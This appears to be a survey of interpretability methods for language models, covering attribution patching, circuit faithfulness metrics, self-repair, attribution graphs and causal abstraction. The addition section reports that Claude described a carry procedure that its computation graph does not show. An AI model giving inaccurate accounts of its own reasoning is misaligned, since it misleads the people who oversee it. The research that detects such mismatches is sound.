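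In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared both estimates with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object sentences. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLP blocks, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. But the fixed numbers can cause errors. If the contrasting activation in the example were 2 instead of 0, the true effect would be 0, but RelP would give 1/3. Some heads also matter only because they change where a later head attends, and a method that holds attention weights fixed misses that effect.

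Another approach is to work out which estimates are wrong and correct only those. If patching changes an activation by $\delta$, then to second order, the change in the metric is

$$\Delta m \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\,\delta + \frac12\,\frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial v^2}\,\delta^2.$$

The first term is attribution patching. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) divide the second term's size by the first's to get a reliability score, and add the second term where the score is poor. Earlier corrections accounted only for the curvature of the patched neuron's own nonlinear function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with it. A five-step version of their correction reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B.

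| Method | Approximate cost for one pair of inputs |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | One forward pass for each part |
| Path patching | One forward pass for each route |
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all parts |
| Integrated gradients | A backward pass for each point, often ten |
| RelP | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all parts |
| Second-order correction | About three times the cost of a backward pass, for each part corrected |

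How long integrated gradients takes to run depends heavily on the version. Zhang and Wang say theirs takes about 25 days per task on one graphics processor for models with eight billion weights or more.

Faster methods can be less accurate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares integrated gradients with ACDC, a slower method that tests connections by patching. At the circuit sizes ACDC chose, its circuits kept 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy on the four larger models, while the gradient-based circuits kept 2% to 15%. To work, the gradient-based circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections as ACDC's. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses 16 networks with known circuits, and found that about three quarters of the errors made by gradient methods were missing connections. A low gradient score is therefore weaker evidence that a connection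 is unimportant than a high score is that it is important.

### Testing the circuit

Suppose that we have scored the parts and kept the top $k$ as circuit $C$. Let $m(C)$ be the metric when we ablate everything outside the circuit, $m(\bar C)$ the metric when we ablate the circuit itself, $m(M)$ the metric for the intact model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the metric when we ablate all the parts under study. Then

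$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0, because ablating it should leave nothing of the behaviour.

A circuit can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose that the size of a behaviour is

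$$6\max(a,b) + 2c,$$

where each of the parts $a$, $b$ and $c$ is 1 normally and 0 when we ablate it. With all three on, the total is $6 + 2 = 8$. We can score the parts in three ways:

| Part | Fall when we ablate it alone | Rise when we restore it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| $b$ | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| $c$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Ablating the parts one at a time makes $c$ look most important, although $a$ and $b$ together produce three quarters of the behaviour. Removing either $a$ or $b$ alone makes no difference, so a simple reading of Strevens's rule about difference-makers would discard both. Restoring the parts one at a time overcounts instead, because the three effects add up to 14, more than the whole behaviour.

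The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the total exactly among the parts. To calculate it, we switch the parts on one by one, record how much each adds, and average over every possible order. Part $a$ adds 6 in the half of the orders where it comes before $b$ and nothing in the rest, so its average is 3. This is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but the exact calculation needs the result for every combination of parts. Three parts have 8 combinations, while the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$.

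The same example shows why a circuit needs both tests:

| Circuit | Total with only the circuit on | Faithfulness | Total with the circuit ablated | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 6 | 75% | 8 | 100% |
| $a$ and $b$ | 6 | 75% | 2 | 25% |
| $a$ and $c$ | 8 | 100% | 6 | 75% |
| $a$, $b$ and $c$ | 8 | 100% | 0 | 0% |

The circuit $\{a\}$ is 75% faithful, but ablating it changes nothing. Adding $b$ leaves faithfulness at 75%, but ablating $a$ and $b$ together removes three quarters of the behaviour. The pair $a$ and $c$ is perfectly faithful, as is the pair $b$ and $c$, so someone who measured only faithfulness would stop at $a$ and $c$ and never find $b$.

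### Backup parts and self-repair

In the example, $a$ and $b$ are both always on. A backup part may instead turn on only when the main one fails. Suppose $b$ is normally 0 and switches to 1 when we ablate $a$. The total stays at 8, so $a$ again seems to contribute nothing. But if we hold $b$ at its normal value of 0 while we ablate $a$, the total falls to 2, which reveals $a$'s contribution of 6. Holding $b$ at its normal value would not help in the original example, because $b$ is already on there, so we have to ablate both parts together.

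Language models do compensate in this way. McGrath and colleagues called it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. They found that after an ablation in one layer, later layers can make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) also describes a second reason why an ablation may change nothing. Suppose that one part adds $x$ to the output and a later part adds $f$, so the output is $x + f$:

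- In self-repair, $f$ is normally 0, and the later part supplies the missing amount once we remove $x$. The output is $x$ both times.
- In erasure, $f$ is always $-x$, so the later part cancels whatever the first one adds. The output is 0 both times.

Ablating the first part has zero effect on the output in both cases, even though that part drives the output in one and has no influence in the other. To tell the cases apart, we have to measure what the later part does before and after the ablation.

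Self-repair can happen without a dedicated backup. A transformer rescales the residual stream before passing it to each block, so removing one contribution increases the effect of the others. Edin and colleagues found another source of self-repair inside single attention heads, where the attention weights always add up to 1. If a head gives two positions a weight of 0.5 each and copies the value 1 from both, its output is 1. If we block one position, the other gets all the weight and the output is still 1. The output changes only if we block both. The gradient doesn't reveal these contributions either, because attending slightly more to one position means attending slightly less to the other, and the two effects cancel.

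Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined. The average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200, depending on the model and the data, and the exact count depends on thresholds they set. To correct for the effect, they spread the attention weights more evenly during the backward pass, which estimates what would happen if several positions changed together. They call this naive because it assumes that a change always affects all the interacting positions.

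### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

In 2022, Wang and colleagues published a circuit for the sentences about Mary and John, which became a standard test for later methods. The circuit consists of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Other heads use this information at the end of the sentence to turn attention away from "John". Heads called name movers then attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

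They also found backup name movers, which took over when they ablated the main ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much this distorts the scores. When they ablated each group with nothing held fixed, the backups had an effect of 0.74 and the main name movers only 0.14. They then held various later parts at their normal values and averaged the results, which gave 1.16 for the main name movers and 0.60 for the backups. Without this correction, a researcher who kept the highest-scoring heads would have chosen the backups over the main name movers.

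The circuit's faithfulness score depends on how it is measured. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the circuit with different kinds of ablation and found that small, reasonable changes to the method often gave significantly different scores. They found much the same for two other published circuits. They list six choices researchers have to make, including which value to substitute, whether to ablate whole parts or the connections between them, and whether to do so at every token. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had made the same choices.

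Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they got the 87% by ablating whole heads. Information could therefore still pass between two heads in the circuit through a connection that isn't part of it, and the 87% may partly reflect such connections. Ablating connections instead of heads is a stricter test because it removes these connections too.

The direction of the test matters for a similar reason. Researchers can run the model on the original sentence and ablate everything outside the circuit, or run it on the contrasting sentence and restore the circuit. Miller and colleagues point out that in the second version, information from the restored parts can spread through connections outside the circuit. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task the circuit must perform, so a faithfulness score depends on both the circuit and the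 test.

### Subject-verb agreement in Llama

The best recent evidence that a few neurons can account for a behaviour comes from a study of how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Arora and colleagues measured the difference between the logits of two verb forms. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher logit than "is", and the reverse after the contrasting input "The parent". Harder examples put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which needs "have".

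Arora and colleagues scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four types, then tested the circuits on 40 held-out pairs. With RelP, about 200 of the model's MLP neurons (fewer than one in 2,000) gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four types. Integrated gradients needed more neurons and took ten backward passes instead of one.

The good completeness score makes this result convincing. If the model had backup neurons outside the 200, ablating the 200 would have left much of the behaviour in place, as ablating $\{a\}$ does in the worked example. However, the sentences all followed simple templates, so the result may not extend to agreement in ordinary text.

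The result also covers only MLP neurons. In "The secretaries near the cars", attention heads carry information about the subject across several tokens to the verb. Arora and colleagues did not ablate the heads in this test, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

The connections between neurons were much less sparse. Arora and colleagues started from 1,000 neurons, which can have up to half a million connections, and had to keep about a tenth of the candidate connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. A person could read descriptions of 200 neurons but could hardly check tens of thousands of connections. Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for people to interpret easily, and suggest grouping them.

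### Results on a shared benchmark

Researchers can compare methods fairly only if they use the same test. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses counterfactual ablation on four models. The tasks are indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions in an easy and a hard set. Each method submits circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network. If $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the network, the benchmark calculates two scores:

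$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 \text{faithfulness}(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - \text{faithfulness}(C_k)\big|\,dk.$$

A high CPR is good, and so is a low CMD. Arora and colleagues report these CMD scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
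| Attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

There is almost no room for improvement on the first two tasks. On the others, no method is best on every task, and RelP's average of 0.08 only matches that of plain attribution patching. RelP has a large advantage for single neurons and MLP outputs, but not on this benchmark, where the parts are whole heads and MLP blocks.

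Submissions to a public competition improved some of these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes one team's method, which discarded connections whose effect was positive in some samples of the data and negative in others. The method did very well on indirect objects, with a CMD of 0.01 to 0.04 across the four models, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it scored 0.45, far worse than attribution patching.

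A circuit can have a high CPR even if it behaves unlike the model. Suppose a fourth part in the worked example always subtracts 4, so the intact total is 4. The circuit of $a$ and $c$ still produces 8, which is a faithfulness of 200%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a real circuit with a faithfulness of 348%. Leaving out the parts that oppose the right answer raises CPR, even though an explanation of the model should include them. Edin and colleagues' method had the best average CPR in their comparison, 2.13 against 1.56 for integrated gradients, but about the same CMD. They suggest the method is better at distinguishing helpful parts from harmful ones.

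Vaidyanathan and colleagues also object that both scores give as much weight to circuits with 50% of the network as to circuits with 1%, although almost any ranking works at 50% and only small circuits make useful explanations. They add that neither score measures what happens when we ablate the circuit. They measure the damage that ablation does to the task and subtract the average damage it does to other tasks, because a circuit might seem essential to one task when it is essential to all of them.

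Their own method, JuntaLearner, scores sets of parts instead of single ones. It patches random sets of attention heads, sometimes holding later heads fixed, and gradually learns to choose the sets with the largest effects. It starts with large sets, which reveal effects that appear only when several heads change together, and then moves to smaller ones. In October 2026, it beat a rival method's released circuits for the benchmark on both CMD and the new measures. The CMD result is more informative because Vaidyanathan and colleagues designed the other measures themselves.

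### What makes a contributor "main"?

Whether a part counts as a main contributor depends on the metric, the contrasting input, the baseline that replaces an activation, the unit of analysis and the set of inputs. The choice of metric can exclude whole groups of parts. If the metric is the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John", a head that raises both equally scores zero, even if the model would not produce a name at all without it. If we measured the probability of "Mary" instead, the same head might rank near the top.

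The contrasting input determines which aspect of the behaviour we explain. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, note that which heads look necessary in the indirect-object task can depend on whether researchers swap the names or change the sentence's template. If both inputs have the same template, a head that responds only to the template has the same activation in each, so patching it does nothing. Both choices are valid, but "the heads that choose between the names" describes the result of swapping the names better than "the heads that perform the task".

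Even with the same contrasting input, the baseline can change the ranking. On the benchmark's indirect-object task in GPT-2, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it used activations from the contrasting input and 0.29 when it used average activations. The test also used contrasting inputs, which favours the first version. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on a software toolkit for this research, warns that changing the test's ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

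The size of a circuit depends on the units it is made of. In the grammar experiment, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the individual numbers in the MLP blocks' outputs, for the same model and sentences. The cut-off is also arbitrary. Sheng and Fu compared the ten highest-scoring heads in pairs of networks trained to predict steps in logical proofs. The networks seemed to share many of these heads, but the overlap fell sharply when they broke ties in score at random.

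Finally, researchers usually average the scores over a set of inputs. If a part raises the logit difference by 4 on half of the sentences and lowers it by 4 on the other half, its average score is zero, although it matters for every sentence. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) notes that most methods summarise a task with one circuit, which leaves open whether different examples rely on different mechanisms. To find out, researchers have to score the examples separately and check whether the same parts rank highest in each.

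## How are the parts combined into an explanation at several levels?

A ranked list of contributors shows which parts matter to an answer, but not how they depend on one another. Two neurons might carry out consecutive steps of a calculation or work in parallel, and the list could look the same either way. To explain a computation as a hierarchy of subproblems, researchers also have to trace the connections between parts and group the parts into units a person can follow.

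The best-known way to combine the parts is the attribution graph, which Anthropic researchers introduced in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Each graph explains why a model predicted a particular token after a particular prompt.

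### Building an attribution graph

The first step is to replace the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. If $a^{\ell'}$ lists the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, and $W^{\ell'\to\ell}$ holds the weights from those features to layer $\ell$, the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

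$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, and about 235 of them were active on an average token. The model with its MLP blocks replaced is called the replacement model, and it only roughly matches the original. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The original had predicted the next token correctly on all of these prompts, but without great confidence.

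The second step corrects the copy for a single prompt. The researchers run the original model, record the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's estimate, and add it back as a fixed error node. They also fix the attention weights and the factors that rescale the residual stream. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, but may reach it differently.

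Third, the researchers draw the graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest output tokens. With attention and rescaling fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another's input is linear, so the edge from source $s$ to target $t$ is

$$e_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined weight of all paths between them that don't pass through another feature. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. If they are 3, 1 and −0.5, the total is 3.5, and most of it comes from the first source. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so nobody can trace the computation back beyond them.

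The graph may have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the fourth step is to prune it. The researchers ignore the signs of the edges, scale those into each node to add up to 1, and put them in a matrix $A$. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the total influence of each node on each other node, over paths of every length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

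For example, if one feature supplies 40% of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 50% of the output's input, this path adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the first feature's influence on the output. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence. It typically removes 90% of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. The graph for one prompt was scored on how much of the important nodes' input it accounted for. It scored 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

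Finally, a person groups the remaining features into larger nodes, called supernodes. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues merged them because the acronym depends only on the word's first letter and the three features promoted the same later features. In other cases, they grouped features that were active in similar contexts or made similar tokens more likely, depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate. They tried to automate the grouping, but no single method covered every case.

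The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the replacement model. To test it, the researchers change groups of features in the original model and check whether the rest of the computation responds as the graph predicts.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" promote features that make the model name a capital city. The Texas features and the features for naming a capital then promote "Austin".

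When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but hardly changed the Texas features. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

Their most convincing test replaced the middle step. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised association between Dallas and Austin would not have produced this answer.

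The account is still approximate. The graph also contains a shortcut to "Austin" alongside the two-step route. The researchers inhibited features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation, which is a stronger change than removing them. Some replacements that weren't US states worked only when the researchers activated the new features more strongly. Because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, some effects on earlier features match the graph automatically, so Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's answer the most important evidence.

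### Adding 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two main paths in parallel. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for that pair of endings, which promotes answers ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

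The feature for the pair of endings works like an entry in an addition table. The model needs some intermediate step of this kind, because a feature responds to the sum of its inputs. Suppose that one feature received the two numbers directly and was active for every sum equal to 5. If $f(a,b)$ is its total input for $a+b$, then

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4),$$

since both sides contain the same four contributions. If both terms on the left exceed the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A network can avoid this by first detecting particular pairs and then combining them.

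Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths separately. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. When they suppressed the final 9 instead, it answered 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but not the 91, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. Suppressing the features for approximate size didn't affect the last-digit path. These results support the division into two paths, but the simple account doesn't predict exactly what happens when one input is missing.

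The model also uses the feature for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic. In one citation, it helped to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. In the expression (4 + 5) * 3, features for 4 + 5 both promote 9 as an answer and supply it to a later multiplication. The model can therefore reuse the solution to a small problem within several larger ones.

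Nikankin and colleagues had found a "bag of heuristics" in other models' arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues found similar rules in Claude. They could also trace how simple rules about the inputs feed more precise rules about the sum, so they called the mechanism a "graph of heuristics". When asked how it had got 95, Claude wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the graph for its original answer shows no such procedure.

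### How often does the method work?

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their own judgement, not a measured success rate, and they published only successful cases. Even those cases cover only a small part of what the model did. The researchers call their simplified diagrams "subjectively determined". A trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph clearly, and longer to test that understanding.

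The graphs are most reliable over short distances. Ameisen and colleagues ablated single features and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the actual effects on other features and the effects the graph predicted. They also made the same changes in the corrected copy and in the original model. The two responded similarly one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged more over further layers. This is a serious limitation for hierarchical explanations, which often depend on long chains of steps.

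Some graphs explain almost nothing. When someone disguised a request for malicious software by scrambling its letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Fixing the attention weights leaves another gap. When asked a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the model picked option B, 1945. The graph shows that information came from option B, but not why the model attended to that option instead of the others.

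In principle, researchers can trace attention too. A head's queries and keys are both sums of contributions from features. Leaving aside error terms, the score for two positions, before the head turns it into an attention weight, is

$$q \cdot k = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j\, w_{ij},$$

with one term for every pair of features at the two positions. If 100 features are active at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for each head. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explained attention patterns through such interactions and added them to attribution graphs. In 2026, Wentao Shu and colleagues proposed "complete" replacement models that also cover attention.

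### The same steps in other models

Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas case with ordinary neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They traced 257 neurons with high attribution scores and picked out 23 by hand. These fell into the same six groups as in Claude: Dallas, Texas, state, capital, naming a capital and saying "Austin". Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas neurons led it to name other states' capitals. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

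The middle step appears in a different model with different units, which is good evidence for it. But the researchers already knew which groups they were looking for, and they chose the 23 neurons from 257 for their meaningful descriptions, so the result is not an independent rediscovery of all six groups.

Automated grouping reduces this problem. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, compared neurons in two respects: which input tokens activate them and which output tokens they promote. If the two similarities are $u$ and $v$, with negative values set to zero, the combined similarity is

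$$S = \frac{2uv}{u+v}.$$

Similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 combine to give 0.32, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. Two neurons with the same inputs but opposite effects get a combined similarity of 0, which helps keep them in separate groups. A standard clustering method then groups the neurons, and language models describe the groups.

On the Dallas prompt, Llama originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Ablating a group that the system had labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Judging by its label, this group combines two steps that the hand-made diagrams keep separate. The researchers also chose the number of groups, 64, themselves. They then grouped the neurons involved in Llama's response to a prompt that sometimes leads it to give dangerous medical advice. Ablating one group raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, so automated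 groups can be useful even when nobody knows the mechanism in advance.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method. One language model described each transcoder feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and then sorted the features into groups based on the descriptions. This cost about five cents per small graph. In 97 of 100 questions about capitals, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing the features in these groups made the correct answer less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely.

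The same method did badly on arithmetic. Of 1,885 groups in about 200 addition problems, only 12 had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most just named digits or symbols. Yet a language model asked to pick a group's member from ten features was right 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so a group can be coherent without explaining the arithmetic. Gemma may add differently from Claude, but the method also ignored the connections between features, where a mechanism would show up.

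When Patel and colleagues applied the method to Gemma's neurons instead, it grouped only 22% of them, compared with 60% of the transcoder features. They suggest that many neurons don't represent a clear concept. But they kept about three times as many neurons as features in each graph, so the neurons probably included more minor contributors.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction provides a standard for deciding whether a simplified diagram accurately describes a network or is merely plausible. It requires a simple program that might explain the network's behaviour, a map from the program's variables to parts of the network, and a test of whether the program and the network respond alike when someone changes a variable and the matching part.

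Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrated this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three numbers. We might suppose that it computes $(a+b)+c$ using a program that sets an intermediate variable $s = a+b$ and returns $s+c$. We then propose that some location $L$ in the network, such as a group of neurons, stores $s$.

The test is an interchange intervention. We run the program on a first input, such as (1, 2, 3), but give $s$ the value that it has for a second input, such as (4, 5, 6). The program then returns 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. Next, we run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activations at $L$ with those from its run on (4, 5, 6). If $N$ is the network's output, $x=(a,b,c)$ and $x'=(a',b',c')$, the proposal predicts that

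$$N\big(x;\, L \leftarrow L(x')\big) = a' + b' + c.$$

An output of 12 agrees with the proposal, but doesn't confirm it. If $L$ actually stored $b+c$, the output would be 1 + 11, which is also 12. A better second input is (4, 6, 9), for which the possibilities differ:

| What the network uses $L$ for | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| $a+c$ | 13 + 2 = 15 |
| $b+c$ | 15 + 1 = 16 |
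| Nothing | 6 |

The last row would also apply if $L$ contained $a+b$ but the network never used that sum. An attribution score for $L$ is a single number, so it doesn't specify which inputs $L$ combines.

The program is an exact abstraction only if every possible swap gives matching results. If each number is between 0 and 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs to test for $s$ alone. For larger networks, researchers test a sample of swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share in which the program and the network give the same output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this accuracy is rarely perfect for complex networks, but a higher score gives us more reason to rely on the program.

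Geiger and colleagues also applied the test to language. They used pairs of sentences containing words such as "every" and "no", and the task was to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A tree-shaped program can solve this by comparing matching phrases and combining the results. BERT, a transformer they trained further on the task, got 88% of new examples right, while an older type of network got 46%. The swaps showed that BERT had partly learned the program's structure and that the older network had not.

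The map can assign a variable to a direction in the network's activations instead of to whole neurons. In the earlier example of networks that process coloured objects, network B represents a red ball as (1.41, 0) and a blue ball as (0, 1.41). If we try to turn the red ball blue by swapping in only the blue ball's value for the first neuron, we get (0, 0), which matches none of the objects. If we first rotate the activations so that one axis gives the colour, swap in the blue ball's value on that axis and rotate back, we get (0, 1.41), the blue ball. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses such rotations to map a program's variables to directions in Alpaca, a language model.

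### Whose levels are they?

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that simplifying a model in this way involves leaving out variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. An attribution graph involves all three. Pruning leaves out some features, supernodes merge others, and a label such as "near 92" treats many different activations as the same.

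The swap from Texas to California is close to an interchange intervention, and it gave the answer that the simple program predicts. A full test would swap the middle step between every ordered pair of the 50 states, 2,450 swaps in all, using the activations exactly as they occur in the other prompt. Suppressing a feature is a weaker test of a program, because the program may have no value that corresponds to the change. For instance, the two-path account of addition doesn't specify what the last digit of the sum should be when one of the numbers has no last digit.

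Grouping features makes a graph readable and can reveal a step that no single feature represents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve, so only a group of features could represent the general tendency to say "during". But grouping also hides differences between the features, and those differences can determine whether an explanation transfers to another prompt, where different features from the group may be active.

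The choice of transcoder can hide steps even before features are grouped. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in the first layer, which made the graph shorter but also left out a loop in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen one another. The shorter graph is easier to understand, but it misrepresents the mechanism if the original model contains that loop.

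The network seems to determine the order of the steps more than it determines the boundaries between them. Claude's answer changes as predicted when researchers replace Texas, and the middle step also appears in Llama and Gemma. Whether Dallas and Texas form one group or two, and whether there are six groups or 64, depends much more on the investigator. Interchange interventions can rule out bad groupings, but several groupings may still pass. If the map from variables to activations can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any program passes, so the test rules out very little.

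## Can one behaviour have several different decompositions?

Several groupings of the same features can pass the same interchange interventions, so passing them doesn't show that a grouping is the correct one. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data determine it uniquely. For example, we can't identify two numbers if we know only that they add up to 10, but they must be 7 and 3 if we also know that the first is larger by 4. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the chosen tests.

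*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which several circuits fit the same behaviour. The network's input is 0 or 1, parts A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. If we ablate everything outside a circuit by setting it to 0, then A alone, B alone and the pair all reproduce the output. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, because they are interchangeable. But if we force A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only B outputs 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves only the pair.

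This works because we know the network's design and therefore which interventions to try. In a trained network, we usually don't.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search very thoroughly for explanations. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One is "a or b, but not both". Another is "a without b, or b without a". They give the same output but use different intermediate values:

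| a, b | a or b | a and b | a without b | b without a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in both of the directions that researchers use. They first listed every circuit in the network and kept the 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for consistent ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logical steps, and found about 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 explanations in all. In the other direction, they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate values under every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

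One circuit can have many readings because we have to turn each neuron's activation into a yes or a no. Suppose a neuron's activations for the four combinations of inputs a and b are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The neuron computes "a or b" if we count anything above 0.5 as a yes, and "a and b" if we count only values above 1.5. Saying that the neuron adds its two inputs is simpler and covers both readings. Some of the 45,543 explanations may therefore conflict only because Méloux and colleagues required every variable to be 0 or 1. XOR also has only four possible input combinations (apart from noise), so a circuit can match it more easily than it could match a richer behaviour.

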